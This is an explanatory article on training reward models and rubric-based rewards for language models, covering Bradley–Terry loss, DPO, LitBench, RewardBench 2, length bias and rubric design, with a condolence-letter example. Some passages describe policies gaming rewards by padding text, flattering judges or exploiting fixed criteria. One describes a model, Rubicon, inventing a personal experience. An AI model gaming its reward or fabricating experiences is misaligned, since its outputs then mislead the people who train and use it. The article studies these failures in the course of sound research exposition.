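Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Public arenas rank models with the same formula but stretch the scale so that a lead of 1 becomes 174 points. An arena keeps one score per model, while a reward model computes a score for each response from its text.

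The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. Training tries to reduce this loss. It is close to 0 when the model was confident and right, 0.69 when it was undecided, and large when it was confident and wrong.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two condolence letters and 70 prefer draft A. Write *g* for the gap *r*_A − *r*_B and *p* for the probability that the formula gives to A. The average loss is

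−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of the loss with respect to *g* is *p* − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when *p* is 0.7. This happens when the gap *g* is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

| Gap between A and B | Predicted share preferring A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.95 |

The best gap still leaves a loss of 0.61, because the raters disagree and no pair of scores can match them all. A gap of 3 does worse than equal scores, because the loss heavily penalizes such a confident prediction for the 30 raters who preferred B.

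Training reaches the best gap through many small pushes. At a gap of 0.2, each of the 70 choices of A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.45, the model's probability for B. Each of the 30 choices of B pushes it down with a force of 0.55, the model's probability for A. The upward pushes total 31.5 and the downward pushes 16.5, so the gap widens. At a gap of 0.85, both totals are 21 and the gap stops changing.

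Few real pairs have 100 raters. If the only label is "A wins", the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Other pairs limit the gap, because the reward model scores every letter with the same parameters, and plain letters will have lost some comparisons elsewhere. If training repeats the same pairs too often, the model can memorise the winners, so developers have traditionally gone through the data only once. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that this caution isn't always necessary. They trained reward models on several combinations of data and base model, and eight of the 18 best were trained on two passes through the data.

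### What the scores leave open

The comparisons determine only the gap between scores. Scores of 1.85 and 1 fit the raters' choices as well as scores of −3.15 and −4. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a letter is good, and a developer can't safely compare a letter's score with the score of a poem written for another prompt. GRPO avoids comparing scores across prompts because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

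The gap also doesn't show why the raters split. All 100 may find the letters nearly equal, each picking A about seven times in ten, or 70 may always want plain letters and 30 always want formal ones. The loss depends only on the counts, so the gap is 0.85 either way. A policy that learns to write plain letters suits everyone reasonably well in the first case, but in the second it gives the same 30 people a letter they don't want every time. A developer can tell the cases apart by asking the same people again. About 58% will repeat their answer if they are wavering (0.7² + 0.3²), and nearly all will if their tastes are settled.

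Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers a response. Suppose the 70 raters would give A a 6 and B a 5 out of 10, while the other 30, who find A offhand, would give A a 1 and B a 9. A wins 70% of the votes, but B has the higher average rating, at 6.2 against 4.5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical result that covers this case. When a dataset mixes people with different tastes, Bradley–Terry training in effect ranks responses by a Borda count, a voting rule that rewards winning often, and this can differ from the ranking by average satisfaction.

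Their own remedy is a reward model that outputs many possible rewards for each response. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response, and a small network turns random noise into a reward, repeating this with fresh noise to build up a distribution. The researchers at Tsinghua University and their co-authors report that the distributions had more separate peaks on responses that drew more disagreement from human raters. A developer can use the spread to set aside uncertain cases, or score each response by the low end of its distribution, which would favour letters that few readers hate. But comparisons alone don't determine the scale of these distributions, so the researchers set a target gap of 1 between each winner and loser. If the developer averages the samples to get one reward for training, that reward no longer shows the split between the two groups of readers.

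### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It builds on ordinary RLHF, which raises the reward *r* while penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the optimal policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for *r* shows that the reward a policy implies is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.

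Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, the constant cancels:

*r*_A − *r*_B = β [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π is the probability under the current policy and π₀ the probability under the starting one. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy itself. With β at 1, the policy fits the 70–30 split once the odds of writing A instead of B are 2.33 times what they were at the start. With β at 0.1, they must be about 4,800 times higher. That sounds enormous, but spread over a letter of 200 tokens it is a change of about 4% in the probability of each token.

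DPO is simpler to run, but it learns only from the responses in the dataset. If other models wrote them, much of the training goes into letters that the policy would rarely write. DPO also leaves the developer without a separate reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists advantages of having one, including that it can rank or filter responses and be audited separately from the policy. A DPO-trained policy can still act as a rough scorer through its implied reward. On the reasoning questions in *RewardBench* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter DPO model picked the right response 78.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

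Malik and colleagues compared the two routes using the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. They then trained it with 17 different reward models and PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The best result beat DPO, and most decent reward models came close to it. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family from the policy, even if it scored well on benchmarks. They reported the best checkpoint of each PPO run, which favours PPO slightly, so the results don't show a large advantage for either method.

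### Reward models that write

A generative reward model reads the prompt and both responses, then gives its verdict by predicting the token "A" or "B", sometimes after writing a critique. Training minimizes the negative log probability of the correct token, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the gap now comes from reading the responses together. The verdicts can therefore form a cycle, which separate scores can't reproduce. A developer has to convert the verdicts into rewards for GRPO, for instance by giving each response its share of wins against the rest of the group.

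Writing a critique for every pair takes far more compute than producing a score. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 79.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a polished wrong one. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that only outputs a score reached 92.8% on the same test, so critiques aren't necessary for high accuracy. The best evidence on whether they help with subjective work comes from fiction writing.

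### Predicting which story readers prefer

For *LitBench* (EACL 2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens, and pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25%. They also required the winner to be the newer story, since an older one has had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until, for any given difference in length, the shorter story won as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all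 from before 2023, and 2,480 more recent ones for testing.

| Scorer | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, 8 billion parameters | 78% |
| Generative model that outputs only A or B | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 73% |
| Generative model that reasons first | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge | 58% |

The two models that reached 78% beat every off-the-shelf judge, but those judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do as well. The 78% also excludes near-ties, which are the hardest pairs. Disagreement among readers limits how well a model can predict one person's choice, but that limit doesn't apply directly to upvote totals, which combine many readers' votes. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 22% a better model could predict.

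The generative model did worse when it reasoned before judging. Fein and colleagues think that written reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality, and Nvidia's researchers had seen a similar drop when they trained a model to write out raters' reasons. Poor explanations could also be the cause, because the LitBench model had learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which itself judged only 70% of pairs correctly. Larger versions of the reasoning model improved to 74%.

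The researchers then tested the Bradley–Terry reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. The researchers recruited 46 people in the United States and Britain, with 10 to 13 judging each pair, and they chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the model generalises, and the result is probably better than chance. But it is weak, because stories ranked first and last out of 64 should be easy to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 56.4% implies a score gap of only 0.26. One possible reason is that stories by one language model are so similar that even the best and worst differ little. The reward model had also learned from human stories, and may not have learned which differences between machine-written ones matter to readers.

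Results on other writing tests support the second explanation. On five sets of comparisons, mostly between edited drafts by language models, the same reward model scored 50%, 67%, 48%, 47% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winning stories on the forum often had a twist or a clever punchline, which suggests that the model learned to reward those features. That is useful for judging short fiction on Reddit, but not for judging a condolence letter.

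### Accuracy by category on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to test several skills separately. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and is right if the good one gets the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from real chats that no earlier benchmark had used.

The categories differ in how the researchers decided which responses were bad. For factuality, two language models had to agree that an answer contained an error. For precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response complied. For maths, the researchers verified every item by hand. The safety prompts have a known right choice between helping and refusing. In the focus category, the bad responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they don't quite answer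 the original.

The remaining category, ties, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, "green" 0.7 and a wrong answer 0.5. The order is correct, but red beats green by 1.3 while green beats the wrong answer by only 0.2, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" every time.

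The table's first row is from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports one of the highest complete sets of scores, and the second is from Malik and colleagues. The next two are from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which tested a model judge with and without a learned set of criteria. The last two are from *VERA* (October 2026) and show one small judge before and after further training on preferences.

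| Scorer | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, trained on 40 million pairs | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 76.6 | 67.5 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 89.3 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B with learned criteria | 80.6 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 | 87.5 | – |
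| Qwen3-8B judge before further training | 52.0 | 30.8 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 76.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B judge after further training | 56.0 | 35.0 | 70.0 | 50.4 | 84.5 | – |

*Support Vector Rubrics* calls its figures pairwise accuracy, but its scores for a Skywork model closely match the four-way scores, so the two appear comparable. It and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) both leave out ties, so their overall averages can't be compared with Malik and colleagues' six-category averages. *VERA* scores ties more simply than the benchmark does, so the table omits those numbers too.

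The Skywork model struggles with precise instructions, even though a short program can check them perfectly. Its 99.2 on focus shows that it can spot a response that misses the point, but that is weak evidence of how well it judges subjective work. Two good letters of condolence both stick to the point, and no category tests whether the model can tell which one reads better.

Training on general preferences can damage one skill while improving others. The small judge's safety score, for example, fell from 81.4 to 50.4. Ordinary DPO on arena comparisons lowered it only to 76.1, so most of the damage came from VERA's method, which repeatedly trains the judge on its difficult cases. Many of the new errors were on prompts where the right response was to refuse. In a separate experiment, 900 more comparisons, chosen where the judge was estimated to be unreliable, raised safety accuracy on unseen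 prompts from 49.6% to 86.9%, while the judge's agreement with people on general comparisons fell by 1.2 points.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also questionable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a prompt asking for a *Game of Thrones* episode script. The response labeled "good" refuses on copyright grounds, and one labeled "bad" is a short piece of fan fiction, so a reward model that prefers the story gets the item wrong. The benchmark can still separate models, though. A database entry for the first version, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench*, marks it as saturated, meaning scores are near the top, but the entry for its successor, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, does not.

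A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it picks the best of several finished responses. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between this score and the quality of the response each model picked out of 16. They also found that the score predicted training results much less well, because the match between the reward model and the policy mattered more there.

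### Length and formatting

If raters choose the longer response more often, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. In the LitBench pairs, before the researchers balanced them, the longer story won 65% of the time. A reward model that learned only this would score the longer of two stories higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the policy then wrote four equally good letters but padded one with empty sentences, GRPO would give the padded letter an advantage of +1.7 and the others −0.6 each, and the policy would start to pad.

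Developers can also run the padding test for raters on reward models, and can measure how scores vary with length. Formatting needs a separate test, because headings and bullet points can raise a reward model's scores at any length. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that RM-Bench is meant to give high scores only to reward models that favor substance over style. One response in each pair contains a deliberate error, and the benchmark varies how polished each response looks. The correct response looks more polished on the Easy level, the two match in style on Normal, and the wrong response looks more polished on Hard. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three levels.

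The following scores come from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same Llama model, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

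The first model did worse than chance on Hard, so polish often outweighed correctness. But only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts are ordinary chat. The rest cover maths, code and safety, where one response is plainly wrong. Preferring polish is harder to call a mistake when the task is writing a letter, since some readers want formal layout and ornate phrasing.

Balancing the data is the simplest correction. Fein and colleagues tested this in LitBench by training small reward models on pairs balanced by length and on a much larger unbalanced set of 1.03 million pairs. With the unbalanced set, accuracy levelled off at 70%, below what the balanced pairs achieved, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. If longer stories really are better on average, balancing removes that information along with the bias.

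Oprea and Bâra gave the reward model each response's length as a direct input, along with measures of toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. Without these inputs, ten language models all scored below 0.74 at telling chosen from rejected responses in Anthropic's comparisons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding them raised the best score to 0.84. The added inputs help predict raters' choices, but they don't remove the raters' preference for longer responses from the reward, and may even strengthen its influence. A developer could partly remove it by entering the same length for every response when scoring, much as Arena's Style Control adjusts rankings. Some of the preference could remain because the language model inside the scorer still reads the whole text and can respond to its length.

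*Patterning in Practice* also tested a method for removing bias from a reward model. The method raised accuracy on the Hard level by 10.2 points, to 52.6%, still barely better than guessing. The Skywork results suggest that a better base model and more carefully chosen data help much more. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a Llama model of the same size raised the Hard score by 16 points, and the 40-million-pair dataset added another 7.

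Success on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee success on other misleading pairs, though. *Support Vector Rubrics* tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on both RM-Bench and RubricBench, a set of 1,147 closely matched pairs in which surface features often point to the wrong response. The model scored 84.9% on RM-Bench's Hard level but only 61% on RubricBench, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, scored about the same on RubricBench.

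## Writing rubrics for a model judge

A reward model gives a score without a reason. If draft B scores 0.4 higher than draft A, the developer can't tell whether B's formal language or its extra 49 words raised the score. With a rubric and a model judge, the developer can see which criteria each draft met.

### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics for training mostly use yes-or-no criteria, so that, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* explains, the grader decides whether a response does something and not how well. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and the verdict *c*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

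*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ).

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls are common mistakes, and a response meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a letter that misses only the optional one scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. A letter that misses only the essential one still scores about 0.66, although Gunjal and colleagues, in the prompt they used to generate their rubrics, call a response invalid if it lacks an essential item.

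That same prompt calls for pitfalls to be worded as failures, such as "does not mention" something, and given a negative weight. If a developer gives such a criterion a positive weight without rewording it, "does not mention the father's death" will reward letters that leave the death out.

### A rubric for the condolence letter

The following rubric uses these weights for the condolence letter. A program can check the length and a model judge can check the rest.

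| Criterion | Kind and weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Ruth's father has died and that Tom is sorry | Essential, 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Asks nothing of Ruth, such as work or a return date | Essential, 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Offers at least one specific kind of help | Important, 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Has 130 to 170 words | Important, 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Tells Ruth that she needn't reply | Optional, 0.3 | Met | Not met |
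| Avoids invented facts about the father or Tom's knowledge of him | Pitfall, 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The weights add up to 4.6. Draft A scores 3.7/4.6, or 0.80, and draft B scores 2.9/4.6, or 0.63.

Suppose a third letter meets every criterion except the second, because it asks Ruth to finish a report by Thursday. It scores 0.78, almost as much as draft A. A weighted sum can't express the judgement that one fault ruins a letter. A developer can add a rule that sets the reward to zero when a response fails a particular check. *Open Rubric System* allows this for checks that a program can run.

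Different faults can also receive the same reward. A letter that offers no help and a letter that is 200 words long each lose 0.7 and score 0.85. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdicts as evidence about a single hidden quality, much as examiners infer ability from the questions a student gets right. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion and predicts how hard the criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The method also selects which criteria to check, because checking them all takes more judge requests as the rubric grows. It assumes that every criterion measures the same quality, which is doubtful for letters.

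Suppose a reader who sees formal language as a sign of respect adds "uses formal language" to the rubric as an important criterion. Draft A's score falls to 0.70 and draft B's rises to 0.68, so one criterion removes nearly all of A's lead. Two people who write careful rubrics can therefore train the policy to write quite different letters.

Criteria also differ in how much they leave to the judge. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for an explanation of why water expands when it freezes. One asks whether the response attributes the expansion to hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check by reading. The other asks whether the explanation is scientifically accurate, which a judge can answer only if it already knows the science. Similarly, a judge can check "offers at least one specific kind of help" by reading, but "is supportive" leaves it to decide what counts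 as support.

### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Much later work builds on an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts that already had reference answers. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric from each reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. In each round, Qwen wrote 16 responses to a prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric, and GRPO updated Qwen's weights.

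They used the rubrics in two ways. In the first, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion, and the formula above combined the verdicts. In the second, the judge read the response and the whole rubric, then gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced the better policy. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to inspect, but brittle and hard to tune. The single score can also take less compute, since 16 responses with an average of 7.5 criteria need 120 separate verdicts per prompt but only 16 single scores.

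A generic rubric did much worse. It applied the same four criteria, including correctness and concision, to every prompt and missed what each prompt needed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap in a shopping assistant at Amazon. 48% of its replies reached the score the company wanted with general criteria alone, against 65% with criteria written for each request. But the request-specific criteria had side effects, such as duplicate recommendations and invented product codes. Adding the general criteria back largely fixed these problems.

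Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on HealthBench, which contains health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Their main result is a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a policy trained on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. The October 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference paper both report these figures.

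That comparison favours rubrics, because the model that wrote them had seen the reference answers and the plain judge hadn't. A fairer comparison is with a judge that scores each response against the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues describe the lead of rubrics over this method as "small but consistent". An online summary of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) gives scores of 31.2 for rubrics and 28.9 for the reference-based judge on HealthBench, and 37.6 and 36.5 on GPQA-Diamond. These figures may be unreliable, since the summary's score for the plain judge implies a HealthBench gain of 22%, not 31%.

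In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9 |

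Rubrics written from a reference answer beat grading against the reference by 4.2 points. Rubrics written without one led by only 0.3 points, although the paper reports that even the weakest rubric method was significantly ahead. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the main HealthBench grades, so a policy that had learned its grading tendencies would score well on both. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its answers are fixed, but the gains there were smaller.

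Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded outputs during training, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score rose only from 24.9 to 25.0.

Medicine and science are also less subjective than writing. One sample criterion is whether the response identifies a CT scan without contrast as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. Doctors can settle that with evidence, unlike the question of whether a letter should compare a father to a lighthouse. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended dialogue.

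### Who writes the criteria

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. If a vendor charged $100 for an hour of a doctor's time and each rubric took an hour, rubrics for the 20,166 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would cost about $2 million. If a model could write each one for two cents, the total would be about $400.

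The physicians' rubrics gave no better training results than the model-written ones, even though physicians had also written the rubrics for the test. However, the models worked from reference answers that somebody had already paid for or collected, and a request for a condolence letter doesn't come with one. A developer could commission a good letter and have a model extract criteria from it, but the criteria would depend on the letter. A rubric extracted from draft A would reward offers of practical help, while one from draft B would reward eloquence.

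Giving the model that writes the rubric a reference matters more than changing the model. Among seven models and set-ups that wrote rubrics for HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score without a reference, 34.2. Rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9.

Developers can also have people correct a model's draft rubrics. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, people revised the rubrics for 200 examples and generally made them stricter. The paper concludes that people mostly fix criteria that are too lenient or too vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics were the closest to the revised ones, with an average scoring gap of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the versions differed from one another by about as much (0.120).

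Expert criteria can work with very little data. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test on 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria that experts had checked. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on four fifths of the prompts raised its average score on the rest from 0.756 to 0.795. Its responses also became a third shorter, so it did not learn to pad them. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same held-out prompts to choose which version of the model to report.

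### Requests too vague to grade

A rubric can be specific only if the request is specific. A request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any list of criteria to cover, and a vague criterion such as "explains clearly" leads to inconsistent verdicts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore rewrite the request before writing the rubric.

Simply asking a model to make a request more specific can backfire, because the model tends to add references to documents that don't exist. A request for a condolence letter might become one for a letter "following section 4 of the staff bereavement guide". The rubric then tests whether the policy detects that the guide wasn't provided. Every draft fails, so they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing.

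QUBRIC avoids this by first collecting the key points that four stronger models include in their answers. It picks one or two and builds a scenario in which a good answer has to reach them by reasoning. For the letter, the scenario might say that only Ruth can approve the payroll and that the approval is due on Friday, so a good letter has to relieve her of the task without drawing attention to it. A model then compares a stronger model's answer with the policy's own and turns what the policy left out into criteria. Finally, QUBRIC keeps only requests on which the starting policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

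They trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares responses to difficult requests.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rules that a program can check | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Reward model, with a penalty for length | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 68.6 | 51.2 |
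| Rubrics for the rewritten requests | 76.5 | 58.9 |

On creative writing, rubrics for the original requests left the score about where it started, while checkable rules and the reward model lowered it by about nine points. The reward model is a weak baseline here because the researchers had trouble keeping that training run stable. The gain came from rewriting the requests, which replaced open requests with ones that have a definite core answer. That this gain appeared on creative writing suggests that some of what the policy learned carries over to open requests. On IFEval, which tests strict formatting instructions, the score fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

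### Criteria that stop separating the drafts

A developer can reuse a rubric for every new draft, whereas a comparison covers only two particular responses. But a rubric can become less useful as the policy improves. Early in training, perhaps a third of the policy's letters offer Ruth specific help, and the criterion for specific help separates them from the rest. Once every letter offers it, the criterion adds 0.7 to every total and has no effect on the advantages. If all 16 drafts meet every criterion, they all score 1 and the policy stops learning.

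*EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) lists three ways a fixed reward can fail as the policy changes. The policy may find ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. It may produce new kinds of response that the criteria don't cover. Or its scores may bunch together, as in the letter example. Li and colleagues argue that new criteria alone don't always help. If a response contains invented statistics, a judge's overall score may stay high even when it includes a criterion about evidence. A separate penalty for unsupported figures works better.

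Their system therefore changes both the criteria and the way it combines them. Every five training steps, a model reads recent responses and their scores, identifies the main failure, and proposes several changes. The system applies each proposal to the same saved responses. It adopts the one that best fixes the failure without changing scores that were already sound, and keeps the existing rubric if none does.

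Li and colleagues tested this on writing and on roleplay, in which the model speaks as a character. All three model judges rated EvoRS above four other methods, including prompt-specific fixed rubrics and the pairwise rubrics described below. EvoRS scored 2.1 points higher than the starting policy on writing and 4.8 points higher on roleplay. The writing experiment used only 944 synthetic instructions. Only models scored quality, so the results don't show whether readers would notice the difference.

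### Grading two drafts together

A judge that sees one letter at a time has to decide whether the letter's offer of help is specific enough, and may apply a different standard to the next one. Comparing two letters often makes it obvious which offer is more specific. For this reason, *Open Rubric System*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies criteria to pairs of responses.

A model lists the differences between two responses, then writes weighted criteria about them, guided by a general document on what good criteria look like. The judge scores each criterion from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and the weighted average becomes the reward. For drafts A and B, this method might produce the following.

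| Criterion | Weight | Score for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Offers help that Ruth could use | 3 | 2 |
| Fits this father and not just any father | 2 | 1 |
| Shows respect through formal language | 1 | −2 |

Draft A's reward is (6 + 2 − 2)/6, or 1. Nobody had to decide in advance that formality would matter, because the criterion appears only when the two letters differ in formality.

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, so the method picks one response at random and compares the other 15 with it. If that response is very poor, most of the others may score close to the maximum. Each comparison also has its own criteria, so two responses in the same group may earn rewards for different qualities.

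Human preferences still influence the system because the researchers refined the general document by testing how well it reproduced people's choices on about 2,000 pairs, far fewer than a reward model usually needs. They report that policies trained this way improved steadily over policies trained with a reward model.

### Adding criteria one at a time

When a policy is trained on one score that combines many criteria, it is hard to pick out the effect of each. If one letter scores 0.80 and another 0.65, the scores don't show whether the first did better because of its length, its offer of help or its restraint. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces criteria in stages. The policy trains on a single criterion for 100 steps, then the researchers add another. The newest criterion always has half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so when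 the fourth is added, it counts for a half and the first three for a sixth each.

The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each criterion, it compares every pair of stories in the group, and a story's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. This relies on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one. To check this, the researchers had each of two models write several stories and choose the best. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts. The benefit grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger of the two models.

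With a fixed rubric and a judge scoring each story alone, the reward kept rising during training, but the quality of the stories levelled off after a few hundred steps. The staged version was still improving after 1,000 steps. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the staged version beat the original 4-billion-parameter model 73.9% of the time, against 57.5% for the fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark the two scored nearly the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training. The staged version also kept more variety in its output.

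The staged version also compared stories in pairs, so the comparison changed two things at once. The staged version used the same criteria for every prompt, an approach that did badly in medicine. Shared criteria may suit stories better because good stories have more in common than correct answers to different medical questions. Pairwise judging may also make broad criteria more useful, because "which has the more convincing characters?" is easier to answer consistently than "are the characters convincing?"

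### What a checklist leaves out

A weighted list treats the quality of a piece as the sum of its parts. The following letter has 149 words and meets all six criteria in the condolence rubric.

> Dear Ruth,
>
> I am sorry that your father has died. The death of a parent is a significant loss, and it is normal to be affected by it.
>
> In terms of support, I am able to offer the following. I can take your Tuesday and Thursday client calls. I can also collect your post from reception and bring it to your home. If you would prefer other help, I am open to suggestions from you or from a member of your family.
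>
> There is no set date for your return, and no work needs your attention at present. There is also no need to reply to this letter, though replies are welcome.
>
> Many people find that support from colleagues is useful at times like this. I hope that you find the support described above useful, and that the coming weeks go as well as can be expected.
>
> Regards,
> Tom

This letter scores 1.0, and draft A scores 0.80. Adding "sounds warm" to the rubric would lower the letter's score, but the judge would have to decide what counts as warm, so the reward would again depend on the judge's taste. Adding "does not read like a memo" would work only until the policy learned to write cold letters that don't read like memos.

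Several results support this objection. Even in medicine, a policy trained on a judge's single score for the whole rubric did better than one trained on the sum of separate verdicts. In the QUBRIC experiment, rubrics for unmodified requests did not improve creative writing. The LitBench model made better predictions without written reasoning, which also suggests that part of what readers respond to is hard to put into words.

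Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, report gains on open-ended tasks from training with more than 10,000 rubrics. They trained a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters first on strict constraints, then on creativity and empathy, and added rubrics to penalise flattery and other ways of gaming the judge. The model, Rubicon, improved by 5.2% on average across eight benchmarks and by 4.5% on WritingBench. Its largest gain, 13%, was on Judgemark V2, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes.

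One of Rubicon's examples also shows how much the choice of criteria matters. Asked when it has felt most alive, an ordinary model replies that it has no feelings. Rubicon, trained on a rubric that favours plain, realistic narrative, describes a trek in the mountains. Many readers would think Rubicon's answer is better written, but the trek never happened, so the answer would fail a rubric with an essential criterion for honesty.

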